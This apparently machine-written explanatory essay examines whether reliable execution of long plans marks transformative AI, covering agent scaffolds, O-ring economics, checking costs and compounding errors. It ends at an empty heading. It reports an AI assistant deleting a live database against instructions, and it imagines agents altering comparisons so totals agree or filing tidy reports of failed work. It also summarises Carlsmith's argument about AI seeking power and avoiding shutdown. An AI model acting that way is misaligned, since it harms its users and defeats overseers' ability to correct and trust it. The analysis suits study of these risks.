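# Superhuman reliability in carrying out long plans as a threshold for transformative AI

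## What is meant by agency, reliability and transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters, funders and AI safety researchers have used the term since 2016, mostly to discuss the largest effects the technology might have without first settling what counts as human-like intelligence. Some of them hold that AI will not reach that scale by answering questions or doing short chores, however well it does them. It would have to take over whole projects, which run for days or months and in which an early mistake can spoil all the later work. On this view, the threshold to watch for is AI agents carrying out long plans at least as dependably as skilled people. Some of the disagreement about this claim arises because nearly every word in it has more than one meaning in the literature.

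### Transformative AI

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition and then added a more detailed one. Under the detailed version, AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

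- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives a transition of that size.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

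Karnofsky called this version "far from precise" and pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition imagined too small a change, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much milder. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than any change after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

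In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that nobody had explained what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean, and they proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Only radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's term corresponds to this top level, which is also the level the threshold claim concerns. Because the middle level is also called "transformative AI", a forecast of change on the scale of electricity is easy to mistake for a forecast of another Industrial Revolution.

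Quantitative definitions of transformative AI differ. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but acknowledged that "substantial ambiguity" remained. Other forecasters use a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, which excludes a future where machines make most of the important decisions while the economy grows at its usual pace. Looser definitions that rely on comparisons with the past can include too much. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so a stubborn critic could argue that ordinary software has already helped bring about a comparable transition.

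The complaint seriously weakens any forecast that names a single year, since two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had come true. It matters less for the question of long plans, because long plans bear most directly on Karnofsky's description in terms of jobs and wages, which can be checked, at least roughly.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes it as stateless, with no goals and no memory between responses. The software around the model turns it into an agent.

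Suppose a company with 40,000 customers asks an agent to move its billing to a new system by the end of the month, without charging anybody twice or leaving anybody out. A competent engineer would need about a week.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, works in a loop. The surrounding program first assembles a prompt containing the company's request, standing instructions, a description of the computer the agent is working on and a list of tools, including one for running commands and one for updating a written plan. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here it might request a command that lists the tables in the old database. The model cannot run the command itself, so the program runs it, adds the list of tables to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back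 to the model. The model's next request can then take those tables into account. The loop may repeat hundreds of times.

The loop stops when the model produces a message, such as a report that the migration is complete, instead of a tool request. The basic loop doesn't check whether the report is true. The prompt grows with every turn, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so Codex condenses the history when it gets too long. By Thursday, the agent can use only what the software has kept of Monday's work or what the model can look up again.

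Bolin calls this software a harness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The broad usage is simplest, with "scaffold" meaning all the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and manages the loop. An agent is then a model running in such a loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again.

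*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, found no widely accepted definition of an agent, but recent definitions overlap a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, requires an agent to make plans, adapt over several uncertain steps and act with little or no human oversight. The last condition is a problem because most businesses want to supervise the agents they use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid this problem by measuring agency by degree along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The billing job requires a lot of autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but not much generality.

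For this threshold, agency means making, carrying out and revising plans in pursuit of a goal, which is close to what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls agentic planning. Foster contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A script that moves billing records overnight without supervision is not an agent in this sense, because an engineer fixed its responses in advance. An agent generates its course of action after it receives the goal. These terms don't commit anyone to a view about machine minds. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean only that its outputs are of a kind we would associate with planning if a person had produced them.

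### What the billing job requires

Planning comes before any work on the records. A sensible plan would copy the data, convert the copy, produce a month of trial invoices, compare them with the real ones and only then switch systems. An agent could flawlessly carry out a bad plan, such as one that shuts down the old system before comparing the invoices.

Execution means getting each step right. The conversion code has to round sales tax the way the old system did and assign a payment made at midnight to the correct day.

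On the third day, a problem turns up that the plan did not allow for. The trial invoices for 600 customers are too high because they leave out discounts that the sales staff promised years ago and recorded in a spreadsheet. The plan now needs an extra step, and perhaps a later deadline. Experienced engineers routinely revise plans like this. An agent that plans and executes well can still fail here, for example by altering the comparison until the totals agree.

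The job is also a long-horizon task, meaning one with many steps that depend on each other and cannot be split into separate short tasks. The company could not give each day's work to a different stranger with a one-page brief, because Thursday's decisions depend on details discovered on Monday.

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. A single attempt therefore shows almost nothing about reliability. Suppose a software firm uses the agent to perform similar moves for 100 clients and 60 succeed. The agent is plainly capable of the work, but it has left 40 companies with broken billing.

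Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task (consistency), whether it copes with small changes in conditions, such as a database returning its columns in a new order (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its success rate (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). Safety is a concern for anyone moving a billing system. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live company database despite instructions forbidding it.

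Their measure of consistent outcomes gives an agent that succeeds at a task with probability *p* a score of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04 and one that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.81, but an agent that fails every time scores 1, the highest possible score. This is reasonable for engineers who want to separate consistency from skill. The threshold claim depends on both, so reliability in that context means how consistently an agent *succeeds* when it repeats the same or similar work.

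### Superhuman in what sense?

Discussions of the threshold often add the word "superhuman". *AGI*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, summarises a Google DeepMind scale on which a superhuman system outperforms 100% of skilled humans. For long plans, though, "outperforms" could mean at least three things.

Superhuman reliability could mean fewer errors per unit of work. If engineers who do migrations make a job-ruining mistake about once every 200 hours, an agent that makes one per 400 hours' worth of the same work is superhuman in this sense, even if it takes as long and costs as much.

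Superhuman reliability could mean managing plans longer than any one person can. A single engineer could not merge the billing, payroll and stock systems of 300 subsidiaries over four years, but companies do manage projects of that kind with teams, so it is fair to compare an agent that attempts one with an organisation.

Or it could mean completing the same plan faster or more cheaply at equal reliability, for example by finishing the week's work in an afternoon.

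An agent can be superhuman in one of these senses and poor in another. A bank might pay ten times an engineer's salary for an agent that makes half as many errors, but most firms would not. A cheap, fast agent that fails three times in ten may be adequate where someone can inspect the result and run it again, but worthless where the first failure charges 40,000 people twice. Despite the word "superhuman", the threshold claim in its usual form requires only that agents match skilled people's reliability on long plans. Karnofsky's description of AI that could do most jobs likewise requires only that its costs fall in the human range.

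### Necessary, sufficient or a sign

People who say that long, reliable agency matters may mean different things. The boldest and most common claim is that transformative AI requires it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this claim when it refers to the "long-term planning required to fully automate many jobs". But automating whole jobs is only one of the routes to transformative AI that Karnofsky's definition allows. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that many separate AI services, none of them a general agent, might together perform most economically relevant tasks. Convergence Analysis, a research group, lists other possibilities, including narrow AI that revolutionises energy production and a totalitarian state that uses AI to entrench itself.

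These scenarios show only that transformative AI does not require long-horizon ability by definition. Some other terms do require it. METR uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for AI that automates most non-physical work at an expert level, "including complex, months-long projects", and no system could do that without long-horizon ability. Whether transformative AI requires it in practice remains an open question. A single real transformation brought about by systems limited to short tasks would show that it does not. Until then, the useful evidence is how much paid work consists of long-horizon tasks and how far firms can reorganise those tasks into short pieces that someone can check.

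The claim that long, reliable agency is *sufficient* for transformative AI is as much about society as about machines. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but the researchers warn against assuming a similar delay for AI, since software spreads quickly and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. An agent that moved billing systems flawlessly would have passed only the first of these stages. If agents worked reliably and affordably across most office jobs for several years while productivity and employment barely moved,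 sufficiency would be very hard to defend.

The most cautious version treats long, reliable agency as a *useful sign* that transformative AI is near. Sarma and colleagues use it this way, recommending that governments revise any plans that assume slow progress once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects autonomously. Their indicators include the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. Such a sign can be valuable even if long, reliable agency is neither necessary nor sufficient for transformative AI, provided that it appears early enough to act on and does not give false alarms. The test is whether longer task lengths in trials have led to more finished work in practice, and in which fields. Software is a doubtful guide to other fields. Reid and colleagues regard it as something of an exception because a program can check the output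 and errors surface quickly, whereas in law, for instance, a qualified practitioner has to check the work.

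## Why would AI have to complete long plans reliably before it could replace human workers?

A company that hands most of a job to an AI agent still has to pay someone to write the brief, check the result and fix any mistakes. If that takes long enough, the company gains nothing by using the agent. People who argue for the threshold mostly try to explain why this remaining human work is so hard to eliminate. Some are economists and others forecast AI, and their arguments do not all support the same conclusion.

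### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because cold weather made one kind of component, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to introduce a theory of production processes in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. Leaving out capital, expected output in the theory is

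*Y* = *nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *n* is the number of tasks, each needing one worker, and *B* is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Each *q* is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task on average. A *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product one time in twenty, or one who always knocks 5% off its value.

Because the *q*s multiply, a firm cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. Suppose the billing migration consists of ten tasks and the company's engineers manage a *q* of 0.99 on each. The finished job then keeps about 90% of its possible value. If the company gives one of the ten tasks to an agent with a *q* of 0.6, the figure drops to 55%. A firm whose staff managed only 0.8 on each task would lose less than three percentage points from the same swap, because its finished job would keep only about 11% of its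 possible value even without the agent. Kremer used this property to explain why firms group workers of similar skill together. It also suggests that the best-run firms would lose the most from an unreliable agent.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that applies Kremer's theory to AI, argues that most jobs are like this. For example, nobody wants a drummer who is on the beat only most of the time. In some work, though, mistakes do less damage. If an agent writes fifty sales letters and five are bad, the company loses perhaps five customers, but the other forty-five letters are still useful.

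*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, so wages can rise under partial automation. The paper concludes that the usual indices of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. This is a good reason to doubt that automating nine tasks in ten removes nine-tenths of the need for a worker. But even where the theory fits, it doesn't by itself show that long plans matter, because the tenth task could be anything, such as visiting a customer.

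Long plans matter because of how the tasks in a job connect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and lets a firm choose who does each one. A person can do a step unaided, or AI can do it and a person can check the output. The firm can also have AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, and have a person check only the last. Each extra step in a chain saves a check but lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If one check takes time *t*, and the AI repeats the chain until it succeeds, the expected human time is *t* divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

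In one example, three steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm assigns each step separately, it saves time by leaving the first two to the person, and the total is 35.4 units. Giving all three to the AI and checking only the final output takes 15.6 units, even though the chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time and needs about four attempts on average.

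This result counts against the view that AI must be dependable before firms will hand over long stretches of work. It holds because the model assumes that the check takes only 4 units, about a tenth of the time a person would need for all three steps, that it catches every failure, and that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. These assumptions fit a short report or code with good tests much better than they fit the billing migration. An engineer could compare the totals in half a day, but making sure that no customer had lost a discount might take most of the week.

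Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in real work, combining lists of occupational tasks with records of what people use AI for. Steps that AI carries out sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance. When a similar step appears in different workflows, AI is more likely to do it where it also does the neighbouring steps. A language model supplied the order of the occupational tasks, but the clustering also appears in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. The links between steps therefore do seem to affect what firms automate. The data don't show how reliable the AI was or how carefully anybody checked it.

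### What a check costs

Suppose a person can do a task for $400. An agent's attempt costs $20 and succeeds with probability *p*. Somebody then spends $100 worth of time checking the result, and if the agent has failed, the person does the task from the beginning. Assume for now that the check catches every failure and that the person never fails. The expected cost is

20 + 100 + 400(1 − *p*) = 120 + 400(1 − *p*).

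An agent that succeeds half the time lowers the cost to $320. One that succeeds a quarter of the time raises it to $420, so the company would do better without it. The agent only has to succeed 30% of the time for the company to break even. If the company runs the agent again after each failure, as in the chain model, the expected cost is 120/*p*, or $240 at *p* = 0.5. But an agent that didn't know about the sales staff's spreadsheet of discounts on its first attempt probably won't know about it on its fourth.

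The company could also save $100 by dropping the check. Suppose a failure that nobody catches costs $5,000, including the eventual repair. The expected cost is then 20 + 5,000(1 − *p*), which is lower than the cost with a check only when 4,600(1 − *p*) is less than 100. The agent would therefore have to succeed more than about 97.8% of the time.

| Agent's success rate | Total cost with check | Human labour with check | Total cost without check |
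|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $420 | $400 | $3,770 |
| 50% | $320 | $300 | $2,520 |
| 90% | $160 | $140 | $520 |
| 95% | $140 | $120 | $270 |
| 99% | $124 | $104 | $70 |

At success rates between 30% and 97.8%, the agent is an assistant that saves money, sometimes a lot, but a person still has to handle every task. Under that arrangement, human labour per task can fall from $400 towards $100 but no further, so even a flawless agent would let each worker complete at most four times as many tasks. Above 97.8%, the agent becomes a substitute for the worker, and this limit no longer applies because the company needs people only to clear up occasional failures.

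At the crossing point, the total cost is about $129 with or without the check, but spending on human labour falls from about $109 to nothing. Small improvements in an agent might therefore have little effect on employment for years and then a large one. Demirer and colleagues find a similar pattern in their more general model, where better AI has little effect until it is good enough for the firm to reorganise the work around longer chains.

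The 97.8% threshold depends on the costs involved. Checking saves money as long as the failure rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by what catching a failure saves. If an uncaught failure cost only $800, the company could stop checking once the agent was 75% reliable. If it cost $50,000, the agent would have to be about 99.8% reliable. Longer jobs tend to make it harder to replace a worker, because errors have more chances to build up, more of the company's business depends on the result, and a reviewer has to reconstruct days of decisions to work out whether the result is right. An agent could therefore replace a worker on twenty-minute tasks but be of little help with the week-long job they belong to.

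Some recent descriptions of AI at work fit this picture. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes cost-driven automation in which the remaining workers mostly handle exceptions, validate results and supervise. It also describes firms undoing or redesigning automation when quality or reliability becomes unacceptable. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a dataset covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations, based on assessments by 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. About 46% of the tasks fall into a "green light" category for automation, and a similar share fall into categories where some human involvement is preferable. But these assessments are opinions about where people should stay involved, and they don't include the failure rates and losses needed for the calculation.

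AI could put many people out of work without crossing the reliability threshold, because an agent that only assists workers can still reduce the number needed. At 90% success, each task needs $140 of human labour instead of $400, so a company with a fixed number of tasks could dismiss about two-thirds of the staff who do them, even though the agent is nowhere near good enough to work alone. Whether that happens depends largely on whether cheaper work brings in more customers. The calculation supports only the narrower claim that somebody has to stay in the job until the agent is reliable enough to go unchecked.

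### People make mistakes too

The obvious complaint about this calculation is that the person in it never fails. Real engineers do, and companies employ them anyway.

Suppose an engineer fails at the $400 task 2% of the time. Without a check, the expected cost is $500, because a 2% chance of losing $5,000 adds $100. With a check, it is $508, so a sensible company would let this engineer work alone. If an engineer fails 5% of the time, the expected cost is $650 without a check and $520 with one, so the company should have somebody check the work. The 97.8% threshold is the same for engineers and the agent. Neither has to be perfect to work unsupervised, and it would be odd to require perfection only of the agent.

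Organisations have had a long time to adapt to human error. Accountants require a second signature on large payments, and programmers read each other's code before it goes live. Kremer gives an older example, Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. In that version of the theory, the most skilled workers take the last stages because a mistake there destroys more valuable work. An unreliable agent could work as a junior assistant in the same arrangement, provided its mistakes were as easy to see as those in a painting.

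People may also be more reliable than the complaint suggests. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a 20-step task requires about 97% reliability on each step to succeed even half the time, and that people do such tasks constantly. His claim about people is an observation rather than a measurement. People who complete 20 steps have usually gone back to fix a few of them, but correcting those mistakes is part of the work an employer gets from a person.

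So the important comparison is between the cost of catching an agent's errors and the cost of catching a person's. If the $100 check catches only nine failures in ten, an agent that succeeds half the time no longer saves the company $80 per task. The total rises to $550, including $250 for the expected cost of the failures that get through, while the person costs $400.

An agent's errors may also be harder to catch than a person's. A manager who reviews a colleague's work relies on clues outside the work itself. An engineer who is out of their depth tends to ask worried questions and miss deadlines, but an agent may produce the same tidy report whether or not the migration worked. In Kremer's theory, workers also make mistakes independently of each other, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If one copy overlooks the discounts, a second copy checking its work may overlook them too,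 and so may the copies working for a hundred other companies.

In other ways, agents are easier to check. The scaffold can record every command, and a company can have an agent rehearse the whole migration ten times on a copy of the data for $200, which no engineer would agree to. Suppose an automatic check costs $10, catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms. The expected cost per task for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time is then $96, compared with $140 with the human check and $270 with no check. With the automatic check, the company can stop using the human checker once the agent succeeds about 90% of the time.

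That is a much easier target than 97.8%, and it shows that the threshold applies to the agent and its checks combined. An agent with mediocre reliability may therefore be good enough for programming but nowhere near good enough for law, where software can do less of the checking.

### From an hour's work to a year's

Another argument is based on how long tasks take. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed replacing the single idea of AGI with a scale. To count as a *t*-AGI, a system has to outperform the majority of experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* to do the task. The time limit applies only to the experts.

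A one-second AGI would beat people at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short text. Ngo's examples for a one-hour AGI are exams, short articles and most of the tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI could negotiate a business deal or develop a new app. A one-month AGI could found a company, supervise a large project or write a new operating system. A one-year AGI could do more or less everything, because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't require a grasp of the whole.

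Ngo gave several reasons for expecting AI to manage longer tasks later. Staying coherent over time is hard even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers collect fewer examples. Ngo thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans in many fields, while the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. Ngo didn't think writing plans achieves much, since the best ones often amount to trying something, seeing what happens and trying again.

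Even if most white-collar tasks take an hour or less, a one-hour AGI would be enough to replace most white-collar workers only if those tasks were independent. The engineer moving the billing system, for example, rarely does anything that takes more than an hour, but the tasks depend on each other. Ngo's scale supports the threshold to the extent that jobs are like this, but we can't tell from the scale alone how many are.

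A task's length is also a rough guide to its difficulty. One reader of Ngo's essay compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser), each of which would take a person a month. The reader expected language models to manage the first fairly soon and the second never, at least without new algorithms, because the engineer spends the month developing concepts that exist nowhere else. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise predict.

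A *t*-AGI is not necessarily reliable. It has to beat most experts on most tasks, but it could still fail badly on a minority of tasks that nobody could identify in advance. Those failures would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to drop its checks.

### Automating research

The threshold matters most for transformative AI if the workers being replaced are scientists and engineers. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* described PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

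Computers already contribute to research, but people have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit. It could produce ideas for better and cheaper AI, which would allow more copies of PASTA to run and produce more ideas. Karnofsky thought this loop could cause an explosion in scientific progress even if the systems were no better than human researchers.

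This argument depends on how much human work is left. If researchers must still do a tenth of the work on each project, and the rest has to wait for them, research can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. At a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. A laboratory that checked every AI project as the company checks its $400 task could get at most four times as much out of its staff. A fourfold increase in research would be remarkable, but a loop that has to stop for human review on every project can't accelerate for long.

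In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky regarded this as the weakest part of the case. He accepted that AI able to automate 99% of research might have a much smaller effect than AI able to automate all of it. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait months for the results. He answered that only a few activities would need to be automated so fully. AI that could develop better computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes might be enough to start the loop. He admitted that this was an intuition and that nobody had worked out in detail how each activity would be automated.

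PASTA gives a clearer reason than the O-ring theory does for wanting near-complete reliability over whole projects, but no single agent necessarily needs to be that reliable. Karnofsky allowed for PASTA to be a collection of systems, with "manager" AIs assigning work to specialists. If the second month's measurements were wrong, the collection would have to notice in the fifth month, but any part of it could catch the error. Reliability also doesn't remove other bottlenecks, such as having to wait for mice to grow old during an experiment.

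### Autonomy and its risks

Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent the development of AGI, reaches a similar conclusion from a policy perspective. Aguirre argues that AI is most powerful and most dangerous when it combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a general system can be highly capable and still do nothing until somebody asks it a question. According to Aguirre, companies want AI with all three properties because it could replace workers "one-for-one", whereas other AI only makes workers more productive.

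Reliability in carrying out long plans mainly affects an AI's autonomy. Aguirre thinks general AI remained a tool up to 2025 partly by design, but largely because nobody could trust it with complicated actions. Autonomy therefore depends partly on what people allow an AI to do. A company could let its AI agent switch billing systems without a person's approval today, but it holds back because it expects to regret doing so.

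The three properties better describe what AI would need to replace a person outright than what it would need to be transformative. In Aguirre's preferred future, many AI tools that lack at least one of the properties, or that people can reliably control, still revolutionise medicine and speed up science. The argument is therefore a weak case that transformative AI needs all three properties, but Aguirre does not really offer it as one.

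Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives three reasons to expect people to build AI capable of agentic planning despite the danger. The main one is that such planning, meaning agency guided by a model of the world, is extremely useful. Running a business or a scientific experiment involves working out which actions lead to which results, often in unfamiliar conditions with little room for trial and error. Without this ability, AI couldn't do many of the most valuable tasks.

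Carlsmith's second reason is that planners may be the cheapest AI to build even for tasks that don't require planning. Training general planners might be the best way to get AI that can learn many new tasks from a little data. Carlsmith compares this to a market where the only affordable wood is flammable, so customers get flammable tables even though they don't want them. The third reason is that a sophisticated system might develop planning as an unintended by-product of training for something else.

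Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that AI must be able to plan like an employee before it can replace one. Arguments of the form "humans do this task using this ability, so AI will need the ability too" have a poor record. People might once have expected driving a car to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had very little. A company might automate a chief executive's strategic work with one system that generates plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into smaller tasks. None of these systems would be an agent with its own plan, though Carlsmith points out that together they would form such an agent.

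Carlsmith cares about planning because the argument for existential risk depends on it. The argument has six premises. The first is that by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI that plans, has advanced capabilities, and understands how gaining power would affect the world. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build it. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power and cause enormous damage, the fifth is that this problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all this at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

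Planning connects a badly chosen objective to the pursuit of power. A system that can model the consequences of its actions may find that money, computing power or avoiding being switched off would help it with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to clean up but does not try to prevent the cleanup. Carlsmith would be substantially comforted if planning turned out not to be especially useful.

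Carlsmith's idea of agentic planning is less demanding than the threshold, because a planner doesn't need long-term objectives or a skilled person's success rate. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as an agentic planner. An agent could therefore seek power in ways nobody intended while failing at too many migrations to replace an engineer. Disempowering humanity would presumably require carrying out long plans well, so reliability matters more to the later premises than to the earlier ones.

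Human oversight is one safeguard, and dividing the work among several systems leaves room for people to do some of it. But Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people as AI gets faster and they slow it down more. Some of that pressure would be financial. In the $400 task, with an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the check accounts for $100 of the $124 the company spends. Carlsmith also distinguishes an employee who gives a bad presentation from one who steals from the company, and comparing trial invoices is much better suited to finding honest mistakes than deliberate wrongdoing. A company that drops its checks because honest mistakes have become rare still doesn't know how often it would have found deliberate wrongdoing.

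## How do small errors add up over a long plan?

In the $400 example, the company could stop checking its agent once the agent succeeded at the whole task about 97.8% of the time. If the task has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, the agent has to get each step right about 99.98% of the time to reach that rate.

### A hundred steps at 99%

The chance of completing two steps is the chance of completing the first multiplied by the chance of completing the second once the first has gone well. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance of completing all *n* steps is then

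P(success) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

This is Kremer's product again, with one agent doing every task.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If *e* is the chance of an error at each step, so that *p* = 1 − *e*, then for small *e* the chance of completing all *n* steps without an error depends almost entirely on *n* × *e*, the expected number of errors. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can therefore attempt about ten times as many steps at the same success rate. This improvement is hard to see in a short trial. Over 20 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step makes no mistakes 82% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy makes none 98% of the time.

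Some steps are harder than others, and for a given average success rate per step, this unevenness lowers the chance of finishing the whole plan. If 98 steps are certain to succeed and two have a 50% chance each, the average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes the job only 25% of the time. Real errors also tend to cluster, which raises the chance of finishing. Over 100 migrations of 100 steps each, an error rate of 1% produces about 100 errors. If they are scattered at random, they ruin about 63 migrations. If they come ten to a migration, because the agent misunderstood the old database in only some migrations, they ruin about ten.

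### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same arithmetic to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He argued in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, the chance of staying inside the set falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", but still concluded that future systems should search for a good answer before turning it into text.

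Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates the algebra, which is correct, from the three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, an answer of about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph, has an even chance of being correct if the error rate is 1% per token. At an error rate of 0.1%, that length rises to about 700 tokens.

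Even small models do much better than that. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of 24 sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The model wrote roughly 3,500 tokens per chain, and in one experiment it got every step right in 87% of runs. If every token had the same chance of ruining the answer, that chance would be about one in 25,000. Either very few tokens can ruin an answer, or the model corrects most of its mistakes.

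Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue for the first explanation. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. They propose that these key tokens carry most of the risk, while errors elsewhere are rare and mostly harmless. Having fewer risky tokens slows the decay, but it remains exponential if their share of the text stays constant. If 9% of tokens are key at every length and each has a 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer has a 91% chance of containing no key errors, and a 1,000-token answer only 40%. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions, but they present this as a hypothesis and have not fitted it to data from any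 benchmark.

Repair matters more for agents, which can run a test, read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent or its scaffold catches and fixes a share *d* of errors before they do any harm. The effective error rate is then *e*(1 − *d*), and

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time if any uncorrected error ruins it. Catching and fixing half the errors raises the success rate to 61%. Catching nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as making a tenth as many errors. But the success rate still falls exponentially as plans get longer, because the errors that aren't caught are never fixed.

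Miranda suggests testing a different model, in which an agent that is on track has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step, and one that has gone wrong has a chance *r* of getting back on track at each later step. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, the agent has about a 91% chance of being on track at the end, whether the task has 200 steps or 20,000.

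Some errors in the billing migration can be fixed and others can't. If code fails to run, the agent can keep working on it until it does. But nobody may ever notice a discount that is missing from both the old database and the agent's notes, and once the company has charged 40,000 people twice, it can refund them but can't undo the mistake. For this kind of work, the long-run success rate depends on the errors that nobody can detect or reverse, even if they are a small minority.

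### Ord's half-life

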